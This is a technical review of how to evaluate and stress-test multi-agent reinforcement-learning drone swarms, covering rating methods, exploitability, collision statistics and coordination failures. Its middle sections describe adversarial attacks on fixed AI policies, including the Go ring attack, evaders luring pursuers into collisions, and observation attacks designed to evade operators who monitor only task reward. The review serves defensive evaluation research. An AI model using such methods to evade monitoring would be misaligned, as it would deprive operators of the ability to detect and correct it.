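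The idea gives different results for Gavin and Bronz's matrix depending on whether an evader's crashes count as successes for the pursuers. The main PFSP pursuers had the highest catch rate against every evader, so at equilibrium they get all the weight on the pursuers' side. The evaders' weight then goes to the evader they caught least often. On catch rate alone, this is a PFSP evader that steers by velocity commands, which they caught in 76.9 per cent of episodes. But the crash column shows that this evader crashed by itself in 14.3 per cent of episodes and escaped in only 0.2 per cent, so ranking by catch rate alone rewards it for crashing before it could be caught. If its crashes count as successes for the pursuers, their success rate against it rises to 91.2 per cent, and the main PFSP evader becomes the hardest opponent at 88.7 per cent.

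A different approach is to ask which policies would last if players kept copying successful ones. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, model a population of $m$ players that all use one policy until one of them switches to another. The probability that the new policy takes over the whole population is

$$\rho = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1 - e^{-m\alpha\Delta}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the new policy's payoff minus the old one's, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. If the payoffs are equal, $\rho = 1/m$. With $m = 50$, $\alpha = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.4$, the new policy takes over with probability 0.98. These probabilities define a random process that moves from one policy to another, and α-Rank orders the policies by the long-run share of time the process spends at each one.

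In rock-paper-scissors, α-Rank gives each policy one third. Pursuit has separate populations of pursuers and evaders, and each state is a pair of policies, one from each population, so Gavin and Bronz's matrix would have 35 states. Unlike Nash averaging, α-Rank handles more than two players and games that are not zero-sum. But each added player multiplies the number of states, and adding copies of a policy still changes the result. In the 70 per cent cycle with strong selection, adding a copy of C raises B's share from 33 to 40 per cent and lowers A's to 20 per cent.

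Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, offer a method that works for any number of players and ignores copies. It uses a coarse correlated equilibrium $\sigma^*$, which is a joint distribution over everyone's policies from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one policy instead. The rating of policy $b$ for player $i$ is the average change in payoff from such a switch:

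$$r_i(b) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \sigma^*}\left[U_i(b, \pi_{-i})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \sigma^*}\left[U_i(\pi)\right]$$

The first term is the player's average payoff after switching to $b$ while the others still follow $\sigma^*$, and the second is its average payoff without the switch. The best possible rating is zero. To choose among equilibria, the method minimizes the largest of these gains, then the next largest, and so on. The method could suit swarms with mixed motives, but Marris and colleagues tested it on other problems, including comparing language models.

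Voting is simpler. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes systems that rank the agents on each task and combine the rankings with a voting rule. For drones, each evader would be a task, and the pursuers would be ranked by their results against it. But rankings discard the size of each win, as Marris and colleagues note, so a lead of 88 to 22 counts the same as one of 23 to 22.

### Training a new opponent

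All these rankings compare policies that already exist. A policy can top every one of them and still lose to an opponent that nobody has trained yet. Exploitability measures this weakness. If $u(P,E)$ is the rate at which pursuers $P$ catch evader $E$, and the evader's aim is simply to lower that rate, the total that the two sides could gain by changing is

$$\text{gap}(P,E) = \max_{P'} u(P',E) - \min_{E'} u(P,E')$$

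At a Nash equilibrium the gap is zero. Game theorists call the total NashConv and usually define exploitability as the total divided by the number of players. Using the formula doesn't require knowing the equilibrium catch rate.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) estimates this quantity by freezing one policy and training a new opponent against it. Suppose new pursuers learn to catch the frozen evader 92 per cent of the time, and a new evader reduces the frozen pursuers' catch rate to 60 per cent. The gap is then at least 32 percentage points, or an average of 16 per side.

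The words "at least" are essential. The new evader $\hat E$ is only the best that the training found, so

$$u(P,\hat E) \ge \min_{E'} u(P,E')$$

If new evaders reduce the pursuers' catch rate only from 88 to 85 per cent, the worst case is at most 85 per cent but could be much lower, such as 20 per cent. A search that fails to find stronger evaders therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability. It may have failed because it was too short, used an unsuitable algorithm or started from a bad position.

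Timbers and colleagues measured how much of a policy's exploitability a search can miss, using poker policies whose exploitability was already known. Against a policy that always calls, their trained opponent found 69 per cent of the exploitability, while an older search based on poker rules of thumb found 99 per cent. Against a policy that plays at random, the trained opponent found 99 per cent and the older search found 65 per cent. Drone designers should therefore try several kinds of search and report the result that is worst for the policy under test.

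Their experiments also show that direct matches can understate how exploitable a policy is. In Leduc poker, one learned policy lost an average of 0.72 per game to a strong opponent, but its true exploitability was 2.39 per game, slightly worse than that of random play.

*VolleyBots* (2025) applies the method to simulated drones. In its one-against-one volleyball task, it trains an approximate best response to each policy and subtracts the policy's win rate from the new opponent's. If the new opponent wins 80 per cent of the games, the estimate is 60 percentage points. The paper reports this estimate alongside Elo and the average win rate in cross-play, and warns that win rate cannot be the only measure of strength. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) also measures strength and robustness separately, scoring strength in a tournament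 and robustness by the lowest result a frozen policy gets while an attacker adapts to it over ten rounds.

Two policies are equally exploitable if an opponent can beat them by the same amount, however hard the weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play and a program that always resigns. Both are fully exploitable, though the first is obviously better. They suggest measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the weakness. For a drone, plotting catch rate against the attacker's training time would show how large the weakness is and how much effort it takes to find. Comparing two drones also requires the same search effort for both, since the one with the lower estimate may only be harder to learn against.

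### What a swarm adds

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a method can look strong because of a particular map, number of agents, reward, implementation detail or random seed, and recommends reporting more than the team's total reward. The number of agents is especially important for collisions, because a swarm of $n$ drones has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that could collide. If each pair had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of colliding during a flight, the chance of at least one collision would be 0.03 per cent with 3 drones, 1.9 per cent with 20 and 39 per cent with 100. The true increase may be slower, since drones on opposite sides of a swarm will rarely meet, but tests with three drones cannot replace tests at full size.

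Ordinary tests can also miss how a swarm copes with losing a drone. In Gavin and Bronz's simulation, a crash by any drone ends the episode, so the results cannot show whether two surviving pursuers could still catch the target. A suitable test would remove one drone, then two, at random moments and record the catch rate and collisions of the remaining drones. It should also vary whether the lost drone disappears or stays in the air as an obstacle.

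Radio tests need realistic failures too. If each message has an independent 10 per cent chance of being lost and the drones send 50 a second, the chance of losing every message in a given second is $10^{-50}$. But a jammer, or a building between two drones, can routinely block every message for that long. The simulator should therefore cut communication for whole seconds, for several drones at once, and deliver some messages late. Gavin and Bronz's pursuers receive their teammates' positions and velocities directly from the simulator, so their results do not cover radio failures.

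Failures that happen together can defeat a swarm that seems to have plenty of spare drones. Suppose each of ten drones fails in 1 per cent of flights, and the mission fails if three or more are lost. If the drones fail independently, the mission fails in about 0.011 per cent of flights. If one shared cause brings down all ten drones in 1 per cent of flights, each drone has the same failure rate, but the mission fails almost 90 times as often. Shared causes are likely when every drone runs the same policy, as Gavin and Bronz's pursuers do, because a manoeuvre that confuses one may confuse them all. A test report should therefore give the number of drones lost in each flight as well as the average per drone.

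### How many flights are enough?

A run of flights without a collision does not show that the collision rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ per flight, the chance of seeing no collisions in $n$ independent flights is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the flights leave possible at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Flights without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
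|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 42 | 6.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row applies to Sánchez Roncero and colleagues' real flights, in which the PFSP pursuer caught the PFSP evader five times out of five. That result is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 55 per cent. The second row uses 42 flights, the total across all 11 pairings in their experiment.

Even 300 flights without a collision are modest evidence of safety. At ten seconds each, they amount to 50 minutes of flight, and a collision rate of 1 per cent per flight would mean 3.6 collisions per hour. A single collision in the 300 flights would raise the upper limit on the collision rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. Researchers would need about 2,300 flights of each swarm to show reliably that one collides in 1 per cent of flights and another in 2 per cent.

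The formula also assumes that the flights are independent. Three hundred flights with the same battery type, starting positions and weather provide less information than 300 varied ones. If they come in ten batches of 30 and the results within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, they provide roughly as much information as 77 independent flights, and the limit rises to nearly 4 per cent. A simulator can run millions of episodes, but they can show only the failures that it includes.

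Finally, the limit applies only to the mix of opponents and conditions in the test. An intruder that learns can repeat a manoeuvre that causes collisions, so a failure that was rare in testing may happen on most flights.

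## Can a learning adversary defeat a swarm whose policy is fixed?

Once a swarm's weights are fixed after training, only the adversary can still learn. The swarm is then part of the adversary's environment, like gravity or drag, so the adversary can use ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning to search for a best response. Designers use the same method when they freeze one side during training. A larger swarm makes the search harder, but it is still a single-agent problem. This is true even if the swarm chooses its actions at random, because the probabilities stay the same.

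There is still a good reason to freeze a policy. Engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies*.

### Three levels of access

How well an adversary can search depends on what it has to practise against.

| Access | What the adversary has | How it might get this |
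|---|---|---|
| Full access | The network's weights | Capturing a drone or stealing the files |
| Repeated trials | A working copy to fly against | Buying the same model of drone |
| Observation only | Sightings or recordings of flights | Watching from outside the site |

An adversary with full (white-box) access can calculate which small change in a drone's observations would alter its action most. One limited to repeated trials (black-box access) has to find weaknesses by trial and error, but reinforcement learning requires only such trials. Some of the attacks on Go programs described below used an intermediate level (grey-box access), in which the attacker could feed the network any position and read its output but could not read the weights. An adversary that can only observe must practise against a substitute, and the results may not carry over.

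Attacks also differ in what the adversary can change. An intruder controls its own flight path. A stronger adversary might also alter the swarm's sensor readings or take over one of its drones.

### Making two pursuers collide

In *Learning Cooperative Strategies for Drone Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Llanes, Williams and colleagues trained intruders (evaders) to make the defending drones (pursuers) crash into each other. The evaders had to reach a goal and slow almost to a stop there, while an equal number of pursuers defended it. In simulation, the pursuers could tilt further and thrust harder, so a lone evader had little chance. A pursuer caught an evader by coming within 20 centimetres of it, but two pursuers that came that close to each other were both eliminated.

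Only the evaders learned, using multi-agent PPO. The pursuers followed one of two fixed rules. Under pure pursuit, a pursuer steers towards its target's position and tries to match its velocity. Augmented proportional navigation works from the line of sight between the two drones. If $R$ is the evader's position relative to the pursuer and $V$ its relative velocity, the line of sight turns at the rate

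$$\Omega = \frac{R \times V}{R \cdot R}$$

Apart from the thrust that holds it up, the pursuer then accelerates by

$$a = 5\,(V \times \Omega) + a_\perp$$

where $a_\perp$ is the part of the evader's acceleration at right angles to the line of sight. The first term keeps the line of sight from turning, which puts the pursuer on course to meet its target, and the second copies the target's sideways acceleration. An evader can therefore steer the pursuer that is chasing it, and two evaders working together can steer two pursuers to the same place.

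The table shows the share of evaders that reached the goal.

| Contest | Evaders | Against pure pursuit | Against augmented proportional navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2 | Trained against two pursuers | 96.5% | 94% |
| 2 against 2 | Hand-designed guidance law | Not tested | 79% |
| 2 against 2 | Trained one against one | 23% | 9.5% |
| 2 against 2 | Trained without pursuers | 14% | 11% |
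| 4 against 4 | Trained against four pursuers | 86% | 54% |
| 4 against 4 | Trained one against one | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| 4 against 4 | Trained without pursuers | 6% | 8% |

Without pursuers, 99 per cent of the evaders in pairs reached the goal, so the trained pairs came close to the best possible result. Practice against a single pursuer helped little or not at all, which suggests that the evaders gained from drawing pursuers together rather than from dodging well. Learning helped the attack but was not essential, because the hand-designed law, which other researchers had published earlier, got 79 per cent of the evaders to the goal. The learned evaders took 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 8.1 under the hand-designed law.

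In the larger contest, the evaders grouped together and circled the pursuers until the pursuers bunched up and collided. The evaders succeeded less often here, possibly because four pursuers are harder to exploit or because cooperation is harder for four evaders to learn.

The pursuers were easy to exploit in this way. Each could observe only itself and its current target, and had no rule for keeping its distance from other pursuers. In the two-against-two contest, both pursuers started inside a box half a metre wide. The evaders knew the state of every drone and which of them each pursuer was chasing, which a real intruder would have to work out. They were also rewarded for the tactic, earning 10 points for each pursuer lost in a collision and 30 for each evader that reached the goal. The researchers therefore chose the tactic, and the evaders learned how to carry it out. But the success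 rates measure how often evaders reached the goal, so the tactic did help them get there as well as earn points.

Llanes and colleagues then demonstrated a two-against-two contest with real Crazyflie drones. The evaders flew past the pursuers, drew them together partly by moving up and down, and went on to the goal. For this demonstration, they retrained the policy for slower drones and made several conditions easier for the evaders. The pursuers started 79 centimetres apart and counted as colliding when they came within 50 centimetres of each other, instead of 20. The published settings also let the evaders tilt further than the pursuers, although the pursuers still had more thrust. A motion-capture system tracked every drone. The paper doesn't report the number of flights or the success rate, so the demonstration shows only that the tactic can work on real drones.

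The evaders are exploiting a fixed opponent, so this is not co-evolution. A rule that kept the pursuers a metre apart might stop these evaders, but it might not stop new ones trained against that rule.

### Adversarial policies in simulated robots

It is not very surprising that a learner can beat pursuers that follow such simple rules. Gleave and colleagues chose stronger victims, simulated robots that had trained by self-play against randomly chosen old opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. They froze each victim and trained an adversary against it through repeated trials. A policy that learns specifically to make a particular victim fail is called an adversarial policy.

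In one game, a humanoid runner had to get past a humanoid blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of episodes, while the adversarial blocker won 86 per cent. The adversarial blocker had trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many as the runner. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the team replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed value. The runner then won 99 per cent of episodes against the adversary, although it did worse against the ordinary blocker. The runner had therefore been losing because it could observe the adversary's position. Unusual behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of episodes.

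The attack was much less effective between four-legged robots, where the adversary controlled 15 of the numbers the victim observed, than between humanoids, where it controlled 24. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) reports a similar pattern in a simple pushing game, where adversaries failed until the agents could send each other one of 50 symbols that had no effect on the game itself.

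This is mildly encouraging for drones. A policy like the one in Sánchez Roncero and colleagues' duels receives only six numbers about its opponent, three for relative position and three for relative velocity, which may leave an adversary few ways to confuse it. But a swarm that tracks many intruders receives far more numbers. An adversary also may not need to confuse the pursuers, since Llanes and colleagues' evaders won by making them do exactly what their rules prescribed.

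### Attacks on Go programs

The robots were not especially skilled, so better training might have removed their weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using grey-box access to a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

Training their first adversary took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead) by tricking it into passing when the adversary was ahead on points. The team then added a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. A new adversary, trained with about 14 per cent of KataGo's computing, found a different weakness: it led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97 per cent of games this way even when KataGo used 4,096 search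 steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Yet this adversary loses to amateurs, so it beat KataGo by exploiting a specific flaw rather than by playing well.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. The table shows how often the old attack and a newly trained one beat each defended program.

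| Defence | Old attack wins | New attack wins | Program's search steps per move against the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passes | 0% | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 0% | 47% | 4,096 |
| More of this training, to December 2023 | 0% | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Under 5% | 81% | 512 |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

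A test with only the old attacks would have made all these defences look good. The new attack on the December 2023 version got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, without using a ring. Training the attack took 6 per cent as much computing as training that version. For the new attack on the program from the nine rounds, the figure was less than 5 per cent.

More search helps. That last attack won only 4 per cent of games once the program used 4,096 search steps per move. But the original ring attack still won 72 per cent when KataGo used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. A drone that chooses an action every 20 milliseconds has little time to search.

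The Go results show that a policy can be far better than any human on average and still have a weakness that an adversary can find with a fraction of the compute used to train the policy. We cannot use them to estimate how often an attack on drones would succeed, because Go favours the attacker more than flight does. Every stone goes exactly where the player puts it, whereas wind, delay and sensor error would spoil a manoeuvre that needed great precision.

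### Attacks on cooperative teams

An adversary can also attack a swarm from inside, by disrupting the cooperation it depends on. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) describes an adversary that controls one member of a team and learns to draw the others into the worst joint behaviour. The paper claims the first successful attack on real robot swarms. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the team may have failed simply because it lost a working member. In its experiments, making one agent act at random severely raised the failure rate. A fair test should therefore check whether a hostile team member does more harm than a broken one.

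Other attacks leave the agents in place and alter what they observe. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that disturbing one unit's observations significantly reduced the win rate of a five-unit StarCraft team. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that targets one agent first and then the teammates that come to help it. This attack defeated policies built to resist attacks on a single agent. Such adversaries may not need to know much about the team. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) tested adversaries that could read only the agents' observations, or had no access to information at all, and reports effective attacks across 22 environments.

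Most of this work measures lost reward, but *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures safety. The victim agents were trained to keep a safety cost, which the team incurs when it breaks a constraint, below a set limit. The adversary has full access to the policies and can add small errors to the observations of a few randomly chosen agents. It tries to raise the safety cost without lowering the task reward, so that an operator who monitors only performance would not notice the attack.

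The attack, called MinMax, first chooses harmful actions jointly for the compromised agents, assuming the other agents will respond in the way that most limits the damage. It then looks for small observation errors that cause those actions. The tasks, none of which involved drones, were a running robot with its joints divided among six agents, a pair of robot hands turning an object, and cars at a road junction.

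The table gives the average safety cost per episode in the robot-hand task, with three of six agents compromised. The rows are four algorithms for training safe teams.

| Training algorithm | No attack | Random errors | MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 46.8 |

With MAPPO-Lag and WCMASAC, the planned attack did a great deal of harm, while random errors of the same maximum size did little. With MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random errors did as much harm as this version of MinMax, so those teams were sensitive to bad sensor data in general. MinMax was still harder to notice, because the task reward fell under random errors for all four algorithms but rose slightly under MinMax.

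Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much an attack lasting one step can raise the expected safety cost:

$$\Delta \le 2m^2\,\epsilon\,L\,c\left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of compromised agents, $\epsilon$ the largest observation error, $L$ a measure of how sharply actions change with observations, $c$ the most that one agent can influence the cost, $p$ the highest chance of entering an unsafe state, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Going from one compromised agent to three raises this limit ninefold, but the measured increase in the robot-hand task grew by a factor of only 1.6 to 3.2.

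The paper argues that safety constraints may help the attacker, because agents that stay within shared limits are more predictable. Its main experiments attack only teams with such constraints, so they cannot show that teams without constraints would be safer. The attack would be difficult to carry out on a drone in flight, because the attacker needs access to the sensor data and the published version takes about 0.6 seconds to compute each step.

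### Does better training close the gap?

Designers can respond by running these attacks themselves and retraining the swarm against them. Gleave and colleagues tried this with the humanoid runner, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. But a runner retrained only against the adversary forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents reduced this forgetting. New adversaries trained against either retrained runner won at least as often as the first one had, but by tripping the runner instead of confusing it. Retraining may therefore have protected the runner against one kind of attack but not another.

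Some evidence is more favourable. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) claims that retraining a victim against the adversaries its method produces makes the victim substantially more resilient to adversaries from other algorithms. As in Go, any such claim needs testing with a new adversary trained against the retrained victim. Retraining has shown similar limits in drone research: *ASGARD* (2026), a paper on protecting drone controllers, cites an attack that retraining made less successful but did not stop. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, argue that existing methods generalise poorly because they are designed for fixed disturbances. They propose switching between several robust policies during flight.

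Population training is a more promising defense, because it exposes the policy to many opponents before any attacker arrives. Czempin and Gleave tested it in a simulated game of laser tag. They trained each victim for 25 million steps, either by ordinary self-play or against a population of opponents that were also learning. New adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to get ahead of the self-play victims. They needed almost twice as many steps against victims trained with 80 opponents, but still got ahead eventually.

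This protection took far more training than the attack. Training 80 opponents and the victim for 25 million steps each takes about 2 billion steps in total, while the adversary needed under 30 million, about 1.5 per cent as many. In the pushing game, two opponents gave as much protection as 16, perhaps because that game has only a few basic strategies. Nobody knows which of the two games a drone swarm resembles more, and Jiang's test of PSRO on a simulated swarm, described earlier, was inconclusive.

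Attackers also need less computing for their search than defenders do, because they need only one serious weakness and defenders have to look for all of them. In the nine rounds of Go retraining, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing to find attacks as to defend against them. They also suggest defences that keep updating while an attacker searches. A swarm defended this way would no longer have a fixed policy, and an intruder might mislead its drones while they learn.

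### Do real adversaries get enough trials?

The other reply is that no intruder could practise for millions of steps against a real swarm, which is a strong objection to learning in the field. At 50 decisions a second, the 20 million steps that Gleave and colleagues' adversary used would take 111 hours of flight, or 40,000 encounters of ten seconds each. The intruder would lose many drones, and the defenders would have plenty of time to notice.

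In a simulator, the same training took about eight hours on four processor cores. Computing power is therefore a minor obstacle, and the adversary's main problem is getting a realistic opponent to train against. Llanes and colleagues' evaders needed only the pursuers' guidance rule and a rough model of the drones. A learned policy is harder to copy from the outside. Czempin and Gleave suggest that defenders keep a policy behind an online service that limits how often anyone can query it. This could work for a swarm controlled from the ground. If each drone carries its own policy network, an adversary that captures one may be able to extract the policy and then run as many trials against it as it likes.

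Wang and colleagues showed that an adversary with no copy of the policy can practise against a similar one. Without further training, their adversary beat two other superhuman Go programs in 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. Without any help from a computer, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran.

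Even the lower success rates could matter if an intruder can keep trying. With a 3.5 per cent chance each time, 20 independent attempts would give a 51 per cent chance of at least one success. The intruder may lose a drone with each failure, but it can repeat a manoeuvre that works until the operator changes the policy.

It is least certain whether an adversary could defeat a swarm if it had only recordings of the swarm in flight. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could fit a substitute policy to the observed behaviour and practise against it, but they did not test the idea. The substitute would be least accurate in situations the recordings do not cover, which may be where the swarm's weaknesses lie.

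## What goes wrong when teammates adapt to each other?

Drones on the same team can fail to coordinate even without an adversary. Suppose a laboratory trains drones to fly both ways along a narrow north–south corridor. Each learns to move to its own right when it meets another head-on, and they never collide. A second laboratory uses the same simulator and reward, but its drones happen to learn to move left, and they never collide either.

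When one drone from each laboratory enters the corridor, the first flies north and moves to its right, while the second flies south and moves to its left. Both move east, so they collide. Neither laboratory could have found this fault by testing its own drones together.

### Self-play and cross-play scores

A team's self-play score is its average reward when all its members come from the same training run. The cross-play score is the average reward when they come from different runs. For teams of two, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, average over both ways of filling the two positions:

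$$\text{XP}(a,b) = \tfrac12\left[J(\pi_a^1, \pi_b^2) + J(\pi_b^1, \pi_a^2)\right]$$

Here $\pi_a^1$ is the policy that run $a$ produced for the first position, $\pi_b^2$ is the one that run $b$ produced for the second, and $J$ is the team's expected total reward. The gap between a method's average self-play and cross-play scores measures how much its teams depend on having trained together.

Suppose ten training runs for the corridor produce five right-passing teams and five left-passing ones, and a pair scores 1 for passing safely and 0 for colliding. The average self-play score is 1. Only 20 of the 45 pairings between different runs match, so the average cross-play score is 0.44 and the gap is 0.56. Both conventions are equilibria, but a drone trained on one collides with a partner trained on the other.

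### Arbitrary conventions and private signals

The corridor is symmetric, so the reward favours neither side, and each training run settles on one by chance. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match on any of nine levers scores 1 point, and a match on the tenth scores 0.9.

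Players that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and score 1 every time. If they meet players from another run, they match with probability 1/9, so their average score is 0.11. Strangers would do much better by choosing the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest. Ordinary self-play never leads to that choice, because players that train together can earn more from the other levers.

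A convention can also give an action a private meaning. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which the hint "blue" tells a partner to play their leftmost card. Players from another training run would take it as information about colour.

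Drones could develop similar signals without a radio link, because each can see how its teammates move. A slight dip before a turn might come to mean that a drone is taking the nearer target. An unfamiliar drone that dips in a gust would then send its teammates to the wrong place. This example is an inference from the card game, but it shows why engineers can't find every signal by reading radio messages.

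### Credit assignment and free-riding

When a whole team receives one reward, each drone has to learn which of its own actions helped, which is called the credit-assignment problem. If each drone adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the team's score, the score of $n$ drones has variance $n\sigma^2$. Detecting a given improvement by one drone then takes about $n$ times as many episodes as it would if that drone were scored alone, even if its teammates have stopped changing.

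A simulator can reduce this noise by replaying an episode without drone $i$ and rewarding the drone for the difference:

$$D_i = G(\text{whole team}) - G(\text{team without } i)$$

Here $G$ is the team's score. The replays require extra computation, and the result can be hard to interpret when a task needs every drone. If three drones are all essential to a capture, each gets credit for the whole capture.

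Better estimates of each drone's contribution would not remove free-riding, because it is a problem of incentives. Suppose a capture earns each of two pursuers 10 points, and each drone that chases loses 4 points in expected crash penalties. One chaser succeeds half the time, and two succeed 80 per cent of the time. If one drone is already chasing, the other would gain 3 points in expected reward by joining but lose 4 in penalties, so it stays back. The pair then earns 6 points in total, although it would earn 8 if both chased. Sharing the penalties as well as the reward would remove this incentive but make credit assignment harder.

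### Avoiding the best joint action

Teammates may also avoid the best plan because it scores badly when a partner makes a mistake. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) showed this with the climbing game. Players A and B choose an action at the same time, and both receive the reward shown in the table.

| | $b_0$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
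| $a_0$ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| $a_1$ | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best result is 11, which for two drones might represent a tight pincer around an intruder. The −30 might represent the crash that follows if only one of them flies its part.

At the start of training, each player's partner acts almost at random. Averaging each row gives A an expected reward of −6.3 for $a_0$, −7.7 for $a_1$ and 3.7 for $a_2$. Averaging each column gives B −6.3 for $b_0$, −5.7 for $b_1$ and 1.7 for $b_2$. The players therefore begin with $a_2$ and $b_2$, which give a reward of 5. While A stays with $a_2$, B can raise the reward to 6 by switching to $b_1$. A then raises it to 7 by switching to $a_1$, and the players stop there because any change by one player alone lowers the reward.

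If B chooses $b_0$ with probability $q$ and otherwise chooses $b_1$, A earns $41q - 30$ on average from $a_0$ and $6 - 6q$ from $a_2$. The first is larger only when $q$ exceeds 36/47, or about 77 per cent. A must therefore be fairly sure that B will choose $b_0$ before the best action, $a_0$, looks worthwhile, and B has little reason to choose $b_0$ until A chooses $a_0$.

Claus and Boutilier also tested players that learned the value of every joint action. This helped little, because the players still weighted those values by what their partners had been doing. A centralised critic can also learn these values, but in its usual form it has the same weakness. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the climbing game to show that each player's expected policy update is the same as with a separate critic.

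One remedy is optimism, in which a player values each action as if its partner will respond well. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), players trained with optimistic updates found the best joint action in the climbing game, while those trained without them settled on a worse one. Researchers still use the game as a hard test, as in *QSIM* (2026).

Optimism can bring back the convention problem. Claus and Boutilier tested it in a game with two best joint actions, each worth 10, and a penalty of 10 for mixing them. Purely optimistic players did badly because both options looked equally good and they had no basis for predicting which one their partner would choose. Players that also considered their partner's past behaviour reached one of the best joint actions every time. In flight, optimism would be dangerous if it led a drone to begin the pincer before its partner was ready,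 so designers would have to confine it to training.

### Three drones playing volleyball

The volleyball experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that co-trained teammates can play well, but that their training can easily fail. Two teams of three drones play on a simulated court 6 metres wide and 12 metres long, with a net at the official height of 2.43 metres. A team has up to three hits to return the ball, and no drone may hit it twice in a row. A team loses the rally if one of its drones touches the ground or crosses the net.

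The central strategy network chooses what each drone should do, and separate skill policies fly the drones, making 50 decisions a second. Training has three stages.

1. The drones learn seven skills: serve, receive, pass, set, attack, hover and go to a position. Each skill has its own hand-designed reward. Skills that follow one another train in sequence, so the attacker practises on balls that a teammate has set.
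2. The skills stay fixed while the strategy network learns from matches. Its opponents come from an equilibrium mixture of stored strategies, as in PSRO.
3. The strategy and the skills learn together. The team adds improved skills to the available set and then trains a new strategy network from scratch to use them.

In the third stage, skills lose their hand-designed rewards and share the strategy network's reward, which depends mainly on winning the rally and hitting the ball. This makes credit assignment difficult, since a good pass receives little reward if the attacker then misses. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalize a skill for changing too much from its earlier version. Without the penalty, the win rate against the second-stage team stayed just above zero. A moderate penalty produced versions that won more than half their games, but a penalty 100 times as strong made performance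 collapse.

Updating all the skills at once also led to a win rate near zero. When only one skill changed at a time during strategy training, some versions won more than half their games. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to non-stationarity. Different drones use these skills in turn, so a change in how one drone sets the ball can spoil another's attack.

The table shows how often the final team won. Each pairing had 500 simulated episodes, and the results are averages over three training runs.

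| Opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Rule-based team with a separate strategy and skills | 71% |
| Four self-play baselines, average | About 86% |
| All five baselines, average | 82.9% |
| Team after the second stage | 71.5% |
| Equilibrium mixture drawn from ten policies | 47.6% |

The four self-play baselines are latest-opponent training, fictitious self-play, PSRO with a uniform mixture, and PSRO with an equilibrium mixture. None of them separates strategy from flight control, so the final team's advantage over them may come largely from that separation and the hand-designed skills. The result against the second-stage team is better evidence for joint training. Joint training also helped against the equilibrium mixture, which the second-stage team beat only 31.4 per cent of the time.

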